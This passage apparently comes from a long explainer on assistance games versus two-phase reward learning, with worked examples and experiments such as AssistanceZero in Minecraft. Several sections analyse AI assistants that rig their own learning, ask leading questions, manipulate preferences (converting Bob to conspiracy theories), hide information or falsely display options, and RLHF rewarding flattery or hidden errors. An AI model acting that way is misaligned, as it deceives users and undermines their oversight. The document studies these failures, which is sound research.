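- When all four combinations of answers were equally likely, it asked the father because he was nearer. Its apparent average was 5.2 and its real average was 2.45, against 5.0 for asking the mother.

The paper's remedy is to define the reward by what the agent would have learned under a fixed policy, whatever it actually does. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now has a reason to write in the envelope itself. Telling it instead to maximise the reward that people would have written if they had never switched it on removes that reason. But the paper warns that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable,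 so designers have to settle a great deal beforehand.

### Why an assistant can't move its target

In an assistance game, the robot's reward is R_θ, where θ is the parameter the human had from the start, and the robot's belief is only an estimate of θ. Because θ is part of the environment, the learning process is uninfluenceable by construction. The robot can choose which evidence to collect, but no choice shifts its belief on average.

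An assistant that knows how polite its owner is therefore learns little from the leading question. A yes raises its belief that she wants the papers filed from 0.7 to only 0.72. It correctly values the leading question at 3.3, so it asks the neutral one. Likewise, a child who reasons like an assistant and knows that its mother always says "banker" learns nothing by asking her.

An assistant can still favour a reward that is easier to score highly on. Suppose the right career is worth 10 if it is banking and 1 if it is medicine, and the wrong one is worth nothing. With even odds, banking is worth 5 on average and medicine 0.5, so an assistant that can't ask anyone chooses banking. The assistant is betting, and its belief about which career is right stays at even odds. Truthful advice would raise the average to 5.5, so the assistant would ask for it if the penalty for asking were below 0.5.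 Even without rigging, a designer who writes one candidate reward on a larger scale than the others will shift the assistant's choices towards it.

Paul Christiano gave the general form of this reply in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's 2016 post *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, where "(C)IRL" covers both inverse reinforcement learning and the cooperative version. He wrote that learning is unbiased as long as the AI's actions don't cause the values it is learning about, for instance because those values exist before its first action. Armstrong answered that this is hard to arrange and that most proposals for learning values fail to do so. Suppose a delivery robot's designer defines "she wants it delivered at home" as "she says 'home' when asked". The robot then gains by getting her to say "home". Assistance avoids this by treating her answer as evidence of a preference she already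 had.

### When the human model is wrong

The reply works only if the robot has a sensible model of how preferences lead to answers. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that its owner answers every question truthfully. It expects a yes to the leading question 70 per cent of the time, the same as for the neutral one, and so values both at 6. It then has no reason either to mislead her or to avoid doing so. If the leading question has a slightly lower penalty, 0.9, the robot asks it and gets 3.4 on average instead of the 6.1 it expected.

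Deliberate steering comes back if the robot uses one model to predict what people do and another to interpret it. In an example from jessicata, a commenter on Armstrong's post, a person likes heroin with probability 0.4, which makes taking it worth 5, and otherwise dislikes it, which makes it worth −5. The model for interpreting people assumes that they report their tastes correctly 80 per cent of the time.

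An AI that uses only this model values giving the person heroin at 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, so it doesn't give it. If the AI also has a separate, accurate predictor, it forecasts that anyone who has been on heroin will say they like it. It then expects its belief to rise to 0.73 when it hears this, and values giving the heroin at 2.3. The robot that asks the leading question has the same fault, because it predicts the owner's politeness but ignores it when interpreting her answer.

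Christiano and jessicata both thought this design was odd, and jessicata knew of nobody who had proposed it as a good way to learn human values. But a system could end up with it by accident. For example, a language model may predict people's replies very well while a separate, much cruder module infers their preferences from those replies. A planner that uses both has a reason to manipulate people.

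Armstrong also described a failure that needs no split. Suppose the robot assumes that people are perfectly rational, and its candidate rewards can depend on any detail of the situation. It predicts that a person will seek more heroin if someone forces it on them and will otherwise avoid it. Both predictions fit a person who likes heroin only when someone has forced it on them. The robot can believe this from the start, so its belief never shifts and its learning is formally unbiased, yet it concludes that forcing heroin on people is fine.

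A two-phase learner with the same human model would infer the same reward, so separating the phases would not prevent this bias. More evidence may not help either, because behaviour alone can't determine both what people want and how rational they are.

### Preferences that change

Assistance games also assume that θ doesn't change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and lets the AI's actions affect θ as well as the world. In its main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. At first, each showing is worth −100 to him and doing nothing is worth 10. Once he believes, each showing is worth 100 and doing nothing is worth −100. Over ten steps, the best policy depends on which version of Bob's values is used to evaluate it.

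| Whose evaluation counts | Never show them | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

A designer might try to repair assistance by letting the hidden part of the state change and scoring each step by the current θ (the middle row), but this gives the AI a reason to convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that maximise engagement over time already work roughly like this. The bottom row resembles standard RLHF, in which people judge an answer after reading it, so training may favour answers that flatter them or hide information.

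Two-phase learning corresponds to the top row, because it learns a person's reward once and then optimises it. Assistance with a constant θ also corresponds to the top row. The top row gives the right answer for Bob, but it would keep him a believer if he had started as one. If he then changed his mind for some other reason, its best policy would be to convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A therapy chatbot that has learned what a user wants during a bad period might go on encouraging unhealthy thoughts that he would otherwise have come to question. Relearning the reward periodically doesn't necessarily help, because by then the person may sincerely ask for more of the same.

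Optimising a person's initial reward can even lead to a life they come to hate. The paper adapts an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he comes to dislike it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either rewards some kind of undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious one allows a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

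They also give a second example with exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and lying on the couch, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised she is glad it nudged her. Many people would want the AI to influence Diana but not Bob, so a formula that uses only the numbers can't get both cases right.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found a similar limit for learning algorithms. In their repeated game, the whole sequence of preferences must be fixed before play begins. They prove fundamental limits on learning to assist someone whose preferences respond to earlier rounds.

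A separate learning phase can also change θ. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. For instance, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although both give the same information. Kanwal and Tran conclude that eliciting preferences is itself an intervention, and they want designers to limit how AI systems shape what people come to want.

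An experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shows how hard this effect is to control. The researchers reworded a question about behaviour in a grid world to try to make people's answers fit a particular human model. The answers moved slightly but not significantly towards that model, and significantly towards a different one.

### When an assistant hides things from the human

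Even an assistant with the right goal and a correct model of the human can have reason to control what the human sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which neither the human nor the assistant sees everything. An action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but left her better informed.

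An assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the human observes if the two follow the best possible pair of policies. Suppose the assistant installs software, which works half the time, and can switch on a log that shows whether it worked. The human can then do nothing or run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without the log, she does best to do nothing and gets 0. With it, she can run the experiment only when the software works and get 0.5 on average, so the best assistant switches it on. Earlier work found that RLHF can reward a system for hiding error messages.

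The paper identifies three reasons to interfere. Only the first depends on the assistant having private information. The other two arise because the human picks what looks best to her at the time or makes mistakes.

An assistant can hide information from a human to convey something only it knows. Suppose she lists ten versions of a program, but only the assistant knows which of them will run on her computer. If it can't send her a message, the best it can do is hide the ones that won't run, so that she chooses well from the rest. If she knows it does this, she learns more from the shorter list than she would from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of human and assistant policies involves no interference, if interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy.

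A human is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot whether a computer suits ordinary processing or graphics processing, and a little about the brand of its processor. If both computers suit ordinary processing, her choice reveals only which brand she prefers. An assistant that will later choose computers for her learns more if it falsely displays one of them as a graphics machine, because her choice then reveals which type she prefers. The assistant doesn't need to do this if the two can talk, but talking could be tiresome if there are many such decisions.

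Giving a human less information can prevent mistakes. For example, suppose a command has two settings. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. A long manual gives the exact values, and a short summary identifies only the better setting. If the human chooses by the formula of Jeon and colleagues with β = 1, she gets 3.93 on average from the summary and 3.86 from the manual, because she makes more mistakes when she knows the difference is only 1.

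Hiding the programs that won't run, or showing her the summary, is benign if she knows the assistant's filtering rule, if she can ask to see everything, and if the assistant is right about what she needs. Emmons and colleagues prove that interference makes her less certain but leaves her beliefs calibrated if she knows the assistant's policy. They suggest that systems should tell users when they interfere and let users override the interference. The false display is much harder to justify, because it works only if she believes it.

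The benefit also depends on the assistant's model of the human. In simulations with five products, when the human chose almost at random, the assistant's best policy was to hide four of them, in effect choosing for her. An assistant that underestimates how well its owner chooses would therefore hide information she could have used. It would also stop learning her preferences, because choosing the only visible product reveals nothing about them, and she would have less chance to notice a mistake and stop it.

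A two-phase learner has no reason to stage a false choice for the human while it acts, because its plan doesn't use the human's answer. It may still hide things from the human to prevent mistakes if its plan depends on what the human does.

### Checking a reward before anything acts on it

Separating reward learning from acting has a practical advantage that doesn't depend on incentives. Between the phases, people can check the learned reward's scores on cases they are sure about, train a trial policy on it in simulation, and discard the reward if the policy behaves badly. A robot that had concluded that people like heroin when someone forces it on them would fail these checks before deployment.

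Designers can check less in advance with an assistant than with two-phase reward learning. They can test the assistant's prior and its model of the human, but not the belief it will act on in six months, because that belief doesn't exist yet. If the program stores the belief explicitly, they could read it later, though the robot may already have acted on it by then.

How much people can learn by checking a reward depends on its form. If it is written as code, they can read it and may notice a missing term. But some faults show up only when people watch the policy it produces, as with the simulated robots in the last section.

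For language models, the learned reward is usually a large neural network that gives each answer a single score. Nobody can tell from its weights what it rewards, so developers mostly test it on comparisons it didn't see in training. These tests can easily miss the errors that matter most. Suppose a reward model scores one answer in 5,000 far too highly. A test on 500 typical answers has about a 10 per cent chance of including such an answer, while a search through 50,000 answers for the highest score will almost certainly find one. A better test is to train a language model on the reward in a closed setting and have people judge the result, as in online RLHF.

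Some errors would pass even this test. Carroll and colleagues point out that learned rewards mix what people value with their biases, moods and mistaken beliefs. A reward learner may infer that people want clickbait because they click on it, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose. The people who check the reward will approve such mistakes if they share the biases of those who supplied the data.

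Checking only the mean reward can also hide a decision that a person should make. For the old letters, the mean looks like a mild preference for shredding, but only the full belief shows that someone should ask the owner first.

Designers can keep some of the benefit of inspection by letting an assistant learn as it works but requiring a person's approval before it takes drastic action based on unchecked beliefs. The robot in the study could then use what it learned that morning to decide where to put the mail, but it would need approval to shred the letters.

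## What have experiments with assistants found?

Experiments with assistants have mostly measured whether they save people work, and they usually do. It is harder to tell whether this is because they combine learning with acting. A clean test would compare two robots with the same prior, human model and available actions, where only one finishes learning before it starts work. Shah and colleagues' kitchen examples make this contrast clear, but they show what an optimal policy would do in a toy problem. Experiments with trained systems or real people usually change several things at once.

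### Learning the goal during the task

Fern and colleagues tested two assistants that did not know the user's goal on 12 graduate students in computer science. In the doorman game, a player crosses a grid of 49 cells to collect a resource such as wood, food or gold. Every cell has four doors, and a door closes one step after it opens. The assistant watches the player's moves and opens one door before each turn. With the better of two versions, the players opened 339 doors in total, compared with 750 for an efficient player without help. The average saving was 55 per cent. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 per cent. An assistant that knew the goal would have saved only 78 per cent, because the player always has to open the first door.

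The second game was a kitchen with eight recipes. The assistant could fetch, mix and heat ingredients but could not pour them, because pouring is irreversible. It saved 64 per cent of the player's actions.

Neither assistant planned to learn. Exact planning was too slow, so they used a shortcut known as QMDP, which scores an action a in state s by

Σ_g P(g | history) · Q_g(s, a),

where Q_g(s, a) is the value of the action if the goal is g and the assistant knows it from the next step onwards. Unlike planning on the mean reward, this shortcut assumes that all doubt will vanish after one step. In the pie example, it would make the crust at once, because every filling needs one. It would then wait beside the crust forever if asking Alice carried any penalty, since it always expects to know the answer a moment later.

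The shortcut did little harm in these games, because the player has to move next whatever the assistant does, and each move is evidence about the goal. Fern and colleagues checked this by adding a search that looks several steps ahead and accounts for how the belief will change. With simulated players, a three-step search raised the saving in the doorman game from 54 to 62 per cent, but each decision took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03. In the kitchen game, the best search raised the saving from 64 to 65 per cent. Some of the gain in the doorman game probably came from better planning in general, because the version without search assumed that the assistant would help once and then leave the player alone.

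They also proved a bound that helps explain the small gain. In games like the doorman's, where a player can ignore unhelpful actions without loss, an assistant that follows a simple short-sighted rule does worse than one that knows the goal, on average, by no more than the entropy of the goal distribution. With four equally likely goals, the entropy is two bits, so the average loss is at most two doors, however long the walk.

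Fern and colleagues' third experiment comes closest to testing learning during the task. An earlier program predicted which folder a computer user wanted and offered three suggestions, but didn't revise them if the user clicked elsewhere. The new assistant made new suggestions after every click. The researchers ran both on 810 recorded requests to open or save a file, with a simulated user who took a suggestion if it shortened the path.

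| Average clicks to reach the folder | One prediction | New prediction after each click |
|---|---|---|
| Only folders used before, and their parents | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| All 226 folders | 1.32 | 1.23 |

Revising the prediction saved 2 to 6 per cent of the clicks. The gain was modest because the first prediction was already good (the Windows default needed 2.6 clicks) and left little to learn. The experiment measured only the benefit of updating the belief, since the assistant still didn't choose suggestions in order to learn from the user's reaction.

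### Agents that learn to ask

An assistant can learn this kind of planning through training. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) trained two neural networks together, a principal and an assistant, on a grid of 25 cells with ten objects of two kinds. The principal sees which kind is wanted, but the assistant doesn't. Each object of the right kind earns both agents 1 point, each wrong one loses them 1, and a game lasts ten steps. The wanted kind changes from game to game, so the assistant has to work it out each time from what the principal does.

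| Average joint score | Principal moves freely | Principal loses 0.4 per move |
|---|---|---|
| Principal alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| With an assistant that has no memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| With the trained assistant | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| With an assistant that sees the wanted kind | 4.9 | 4.0 |

The assistant without memory can't use what it saw earlier in the game, so the second and third rows show how much learning within the game adds to the score. It adds 0.5 points when the principal can move without penalty and 1.6 points when moving carries a large penalty. The last row gives an upper bound for any assistant that has to learn, and the trained assistant scores within 0.4 points of it.

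A robot that needed a complete demonstration would learn which kind the principal wanted only when the game was over, so it would score the same as the principal alone. This is a weak baseline, because the trained assistant could often identify the right kind from a single move of the principal, or from the principal staying still. A two-phase robot that watched for one or two steps and then started work would probably do nearly as well as the trained assistant, but Woodward and colleagues did not include one.

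In two further experiments, the assistant acted to get information. When each agent could see only the neighbouring cells, the assistant followed the principal until it saw a move that revealed the goal, then collected objects by itself. In a small L-shaped corridor with one object, the assistant knew the goal in half the games, so the principal had a reason not to use moves to communicate it. In the other half, the assistant stepped into the principal's view, which worked as a question. The principal then took one step towards the object if it was worth collecting. The researchers had not programmed either behaviour.

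Ten people unfamiliar with the project then took the principal's place, each playing 20 games with an assistant and 20 alone. They scored 4.2 with the assistant and 3.8 alone, while the assistant and its original partner scored 4.6. The assistant went for the wrong fruit in 12 per cent of the games with people. Excluding those games, people and the assistant did as well as the trained pairs, so the lower score came from the assistant misinterpreting people's behaviour rather than from poor coordination. The assistant had learned the habits of one artificial partner, and people didn't share all of them.

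### Watching first, then taking over

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* includes two-phase robots. Its advising assistant suggests one action at each step and infers the person's reward and biases from how the person responds. The people were simulated. In one task they managed the stock of three products for 50 steps, and some overestimated demand while others underestimated it.

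The two-phase robot watched the person work alone for some steps, inferred the person's reward and biases, and then took over permanently. In another approach, which the paper calls partial automation, the robot did the work but could hand control back to the person for a step whenever it was too unsure, and learn from what the person did.

| Help with the stock | Average total reward (standard error) |
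|---|---|
| None | 123.7 (11.7) |
| Watch first, then take over | 165.6 (9.0) |
| Take over, hand back control when unsure | 163.1 (8.7) |
| Advise, and sometimes act directly | 175.0 (8.3) |
| Advise only | 185.5 (8.5) |
| Take over, knowing the true reward | 187.6 (7.6) |

The second and third robots are the best-matched pair. They make the same inferences about the same simulated people, and the main difference is that only one can go back to learning. That robot scored 2.5 points lower, which is well within the noise of 20 runs.

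By the containment argument, a perfect planner that can hand back control can't do worse on average than the two-phase robot, because it could hand over the first ten steps and then keep control, but the planner in the experiment was approximate. The comparison also favoured the two-phase robot, because its score is the best of five switching times (after 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 steps), chosen after the results were known. Each step of learning also lowered both robots' scores, since a biased person had to manage the stock without advice. The experiment therefore gives no sign of a large benefit from joining the phases, but it doesn't show that joining them is useless.

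The advising assistant did much better than both, almost matching the robot that knew the reward. It also combines learning with acting, but according to the paper, this doesn't account for most of its advantage. Its inferences were slightly more accurate, but not by enough to explain the difference. The main reason seems to be that a person can reject bad advice, whereas a robot that acts on a mistaken belief causes harm directly.

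The second task was to plan a day trip from 100 places to visit. The methods were compared over 75 runs by how many interactions (answers or actions) each needed from the person. One baseline first asked the questions with the highest expected information gain and then planned the trip alone. The advising assistant beat every baseline only from 18 interactions onwards, because it couldn't change the plan and needed the person to add each place. A version that could also edit the plan directly was ahead from 8 interactions. In the stock task, a person who could spare only a few actions did best by letting a robot take over at once and act on its prior without learning anything.

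About half of the simulated travellers refused to add any place more than 500 metres from their current route. An assistant that inferred whether a traveller had this bias did better than assistants that assumed everybody or nobody had it. Wrong assumptions about what people know about their own wishes can cause much greater losses.

### When people don't yet know what they want

Chan and colleagues measured this loss in the assistive bandit, where the robot sees the human's requests but not the rewards. They used four arms that give a reward of 0 or 1, over 50 rounds, and simulated several ways the human might learn which arm she likes. For each way of learning, they trained one robot with the correct model of it. They also tested a robot that assumed she already knew the best arm and sometimes asked for a different one by mistake.

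| How the human chooses | Gain with the correct model | Gain if the robot assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the arm with the best record so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Same arm after a 1, another after a 0 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each arm as often as it is likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Best record plus a bonus for less familiar arms, with noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| A near-optimal learning rule | −0.71 | −1.50 |

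The gains are measured in total payoff compared with having no robot. When the robot made the wrong assumption, its help was worse than none in four cases out of five. The pair can get stuck on a worse arm that looked good early on. Chan and colleagues also tested the inference alone. After watching five choices, a robot with the wrong assumption estimated the payoffs less accurately than it had at the start for three of the five learners.

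Even an assistant with the right model of the learner didn't help when the learner was near-optimal, which the researchers attributed to the assistant's imperfect training. An assistant that only approximates the best policy can therefore do harm, while an optimal one would at worst have no effect.

A wrong model of how the person learns often did less harm than assuming that she had nothing to learn. A robot trained for the first learner in the table also helped the next three, by 0.33 to 1.76 points. The easiest learners to help were those whose choices revealed the most about their payoffs. Across the learners and some variants of them, the information in the first five choices had a correlation of −0.82 with the assisted pair's regret.

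Every robot in this experiment learned and acted within the same task, so the experiment tests the human model, not the separation of phases. Another version is relevant to the phases. In it, the robot went first in each round and either pulled an arm itself or let the human pull one. The trained robot showed her the options, watched her choices and then acted on them, so the solution to an assistance problem can look like a sequence of phases. But the first stage, which taught her, appeared only when the robot's model allowed for her learning, and a designer who began with a phase of watching her would have left it out.

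### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, assistance games in experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* studies a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰. A human and an assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Each cell can hold one of ten block types, counting air. Only the human sees the blueprint. Both can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. There are more than 20,000 actions in total, though most are impossible at any given moment. Both receive a point for each correct placement or removal and lose a point for each wrong one.

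If the assistant thinks a block is right with probability p, placing it is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so it should build only where it is more than 50 per cent sure. At the start, it is rarely that sure about any cell above the ground.

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that adjusts a policy directly in response to the rewards it gets. PPO easily learned to build houses when given the blueprint. Without the blueprint, placing blocks usually lost points early in training, and PPO ended up building almost nothing. The shared reward was also a noisy signal because it depended on the human's actions too. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this might give the assistant a reason to stop the human from building so that it could do the work itself.

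The paper's own method, also called AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AssistanceZero separates predicting what the human wants from planning what to do.

1. A neural network reads the whole history of the game. It outputs a probability for each block type in each cell, a prediction of the human's next action, a list of promising actions for the assistant, and an estimate of the total reward still to come.
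2. A tree search tries out possible futures. It picks an action for the assistant, draws a human action from the prediction, works out the new state of the house, and adds both actions to the history. It then repeats this from the longer history.
3. The assistant takes an action that did well in the search.
4. After each batch of games, training moves the predictions towards the real blueprint and the human's real actions, the list of promising actions towards the search's choices, and the estimate of future reward towards what the pair actually earned.

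Two-phase learning also separates prediction from planning, but the search here is different. It adds each imagined human action to the history, and the network uses that longer history to evaluate what comes next. The value of an action can therefore reflect what the assistant will have learned by then, as in the assistance equation with b′ on its right-hand side.

The researchers tested each assistant in 1,000 games on houses it hadn't seen in training. Its partner was a simulated human that imitates recorded players.

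| Assistant | Share of house finished | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the pair finished more of the house and the human placed or broke 21 per cent fewer blocks. Turning off the search after training made no difference (80.2 per cent and 158 actions), so the network had already learned what the search could add. But the table compares two ways of training an assistant for the same assistance game, PPO and AssistanceZero, and does not include a reward learner.

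The choice of simulated human also mattered. The researchers recorded 18 games by five people, with an experienced player as the assistant in half of the games, and built eight models of how people play. After three minutes, real people had finished 25 per cent of a house. A model that planned purely for reward had finished 82 per cent, and one that purely imitated the recordings 9 per cent. A model that combined imitation with planning had finished 26 per cent, and the researchers used it to train the assistant for their remaining tests.

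### Assistance compared with imitation

*AssistanceZero* then compares its assistant with two built the way developers build language models. For the first, the researchers generated 10,000 games by a simulated human, removed the blueprint, and trained a network to predict the human's next action. The resulting assistant acts when it is confident about what the human would do next, much like code autocomplete. For the second, they trained that network further to imitate the experienced assistant in the recorded games, which corresponds to supervised fine-tuning, the step before RLHF.

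| Assistant | Share of house finished | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | |
| Pretraining | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The human alone does better here than in the previous table because this is the combined model, which builds faster.

The result is clear, but neither baseline is a two-phase learner. Both are networks with memory that take the game so far as input, so their predictions about the house change as the human builds, as AssistanceZero's do. They had no reward to maximise and no partner to practise with, whereas AssistanceZero practised with a simulated human and learned from the true blueprint after each game. The fine-tuned network also had only nine games of expert help to imitate, though the researchers tried 540 combinations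 of training settings to make the best use of them.

The researchers left out RLHF because it usually relies on people comparing single responses, and more than half of an assistant's actions in this game are movements. People can't easily judge whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up.

In a test with real people, each participant built the same house five times: once for practice, then in random order alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Differences in skill between participants can't explain these results, because each person built under all the conditions.

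Some of the assistant's behaviour matches what the theory predicts. When a player had marked the outline of a foundation, the assistant started to dig out the inside. Digging a foundation, like making the pie crust, requires little knowledge of the finished product. When a player began a roof, the assistant worked out its shape and completed it, which left the player free to build elsewhere.

The assistant also learned from corrections. In one game it had built the stone walls one block too high. The player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the others. If the correction lowers its confidence that each remaining extra block belongs there from 0.7 to 0.1, leaving a block adds no value and breaking it is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A robot that had fixed its belief before building would leave the walls too high. But a robot that kept updating its belief without planning to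 learn would also remove the blocks, so this behaviour shows the benefit of updating, not of planning to learn.

### The comparison that would test it

Recent experiments have not compared assistance with two-phase learning. Lazarski and Fisac compare two robots in a block-building simulation. Both update their beliefs after each human move, but only one expects the human to choose moves that reveal her goal. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), 50 people questioned simulated shoppers for up to 15 turns and then ranked 15 products. They put the right one first 48 per cent of the time, but all the learning in this task comes before the only decision, so learning and acting cannot be combined.

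In the household test of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, the assistant that asked all its questions before cooking beat rivals that could ask while they worked. Even without examples of other people's preferences, it satisfied 49.5 per cent of new users' preferences, about as many as an assistant that always asked, with an eleventh of the questions. This seems to favour separate phases, but the assistant also chose its questions by a different method from its rivals. A fair test would use one method for choosing questions and change only whether the assistant may ask after it has started to cook. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues write that this will need new ways of estimating the value of a question.

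The Minecraft game could already support most of a clean comparison, using three robots that share the same prediction network and simulated human.

| Robot | Belief about the house during the work | What the search assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Two-phase | fixed after the first k steps | no further learning |
| Updating | revised after every step | no further learning |
| Assistant | revised after every step | the belief will change as the human acts |

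The gap between the first two robots would measure the value of continuing to learn, and the gap between the last two would measure the value of planning for that learning. The researchers would have to choose the best k on separate houses, so that the two-phase robot is neither held back by a poor k nor helped by one tuned to the test houses. Each robot would also need its own estimate of future reward, because an estimate trained for the assistant already includes the benefit of later learning and would give the other two some of that benefit.

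The updating robot and the assistant would probably score about the same in this game, as they did in Fern and colleagues' kitchen game, because the human keeps building and so keeps supplying evidence. To tell them apart, the game would need to let the robot ask the human questions at a small penalty, and include periods when she is away and can't answer. The assistant could then dig foundations while she was out and save its questions for her return. The test would also need real people, who may not answer when the simulated human would.

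## What does assistance cost to compute, and can trained models acquire it?

Of the three robots in that comparison, the assistant has by far the hardest policy to compute. A two-phase learner first fits a reward to people's answers, which is supervised learning with each answer as a labelled example. It then maximises that reward, which is ordinary planning or reinforcement learning. Assistance combines these problems into a POMDP, and exact planning for POMDPs is intractable in general.

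### How fast the beliefs multiply

Shah explained on TalkRL that an optimal assistant has to keep a probability for every reward function Alice might have, and revise all of them whenever she does something. If the owner of the study has ten independent yes-or-no preferences, θ has 1,024 possible values. With 30, it has over a billion.

Planning makes this worse, because the assistant needs the value of every belief it might reach. Suppose the owner gives one clue about each preference at every step, and each clue is right 70 per cent of the time. After ten steps, the belief about one preference depends only on how many of its ten clues pointed to yes, so there are 11 possible beliefs about that preference.

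| Yes-or-no preferences | Values of θ | Possible beliefs after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 2 | 4 | 121 |
| 5 | 32 | 161,051 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 26 billion |

A two-phase learner that stops learning after ten steps plans for only the one of these beliefs it then holds. If the study has 100 physical states, the learner computes 100 values for each step of its plan. An exact assistant with ten preferences to learn computes 100 × 26 billion values for the tenth step alone. It could split the problem into ten small ones if the preferences never competed for its time, but a robot that can do only one thing at a time usually has to choose between them.

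The table also applies only if the clues mean the same thing whatever the robot does. If their meaning depends on the robot's last action, the order of events matters and fewer histories lead to the same belief. With three possible human actions and four robot actions, there are 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, ten-step histories, even with only one preference to learn.

Practical assistants therefore store a rough version of the belief. For the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses in *AssistanceZero*, the network outputs only 11,000 numbers, one for each block type in each cell. These are enough to score a placement, because the reward for a block depends only on its own cell, but they leave out how the cells are related. A house that is equally likely to be all stone or all wood gets the same numbers as a random mixture of the two. The search recovers some of this information, because after it simulates the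 human placing a stone block, the network makes new predictions for the other cells.

The REVOIR assistant of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues keeps five guesses about what the user means, considers five candidate questions and looks one question ahead. If it simulated an answer to every question under every guess, it would need 25 answers per turn, or 625 to look two questions ahead.

### Predicting people

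An assistant also uses its human model to predict how people will respond to actions it has not yet taken, so it needs a model that stays accurate in unfamiliar situations.

Developers can't get such a model by training the assistant with real people from the start, because nobody can sit through a million practice episodes. On TalkRL, Shah gave this as the main reason working with people is harder than working with simulated partners. He added that people differ and change as they learn the task. Developers sometimes have a simulated partner take occasional random actions, but he thought the result still looked artificial.

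Practising with a copy of itself, as programs do to learn chess, doesn't solve the problem either. In a competitive game, each copy gains by exploiting the other's mistakes, so the mistakes disappear. In a game with a shared reward, two copies can settle on a private code, such as tapping the desk twice to mean "file the papers". They then get the highest possible score, and training doesn't reveal that no one else would understand the code.

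The simplest theory also assumes that a person's next action depends only on the current state and θ. *AssistanceZero* found that a model with memory of the person's earlier actions predicted real players better. But the planner has more to keep track of when it uses such a model.

### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

Until 2026, no algorithm for assistance games had been proven to learn to play well in a reasonable amount of time. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues gave the first such algorithms. They apply to a repeated game in which the human has a wish in each round, and the assistant sees her action and the reward but not the wish.

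The first obstacle is the number of possible pairs of human and assistant policies. With N wishes, M_H human actions and M_A assistant actions, there are M_H^N · M_A^(M_H) pairs. For ten wishes, three human actions and four assistant actions, this is about 3.8 million. For ten wishes, 20 human actions and ten assistant actions, it is about 10³³.

Much of this choice is unnecessary. Once the robot has a fixed response to each human action, the human's best policy is easy to find, because for each wish she takes the action that leads to the best result. The remaining problem is choosing the robot's responses. Suppose she has two buttons and six equally likely wishes, and the robot can do three jobs.

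- Job A satisfies wishes 1, 2, 3 and 4.
- Job B satisfies wishes 1, 2 and 5.
- Job C satisfies wishes 3, 4 and 6.

Attaching the best single job first gives A, and adding B or C then brings the total to five wishes. The best choice is B and C, which together satisfy all six. Each further job adds less when the robot already has more jobs to offer, and these diminishing returns let the algorithms guarantee about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of the best joint policy's reward, less the regret.

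That percentage can't be improved in general. Choosing jobs for buttons is a version of the maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 63 per cent of the best coverage is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues extend this result to learning by showing that no efficient algorithm can do better in every assistance game unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false. The limit applies to the worst case, and in the example even the simple method of taking the best job first reaches 83 per cent.

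The second obstacle is that the human and the assistant learn separately. In the algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the human's algorithm works out what an imaginary coordinator would tell both players to do, and she plays her half. The assistant learns by trial which response earns the most reward after each of her actions. It falls behind whenever she changes plan, so her algorithm changes plan only about √T times in T rounds. An assistant that has to follow S changes has a regret of about √(T·S), and setting S to √T gives the regret of order T^(3/4). For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 changes and a regret of 1,000. If the two have agreed on a code beforehand, she can signal each new plan in a few actions, and the regret falls to about √T, or 100.

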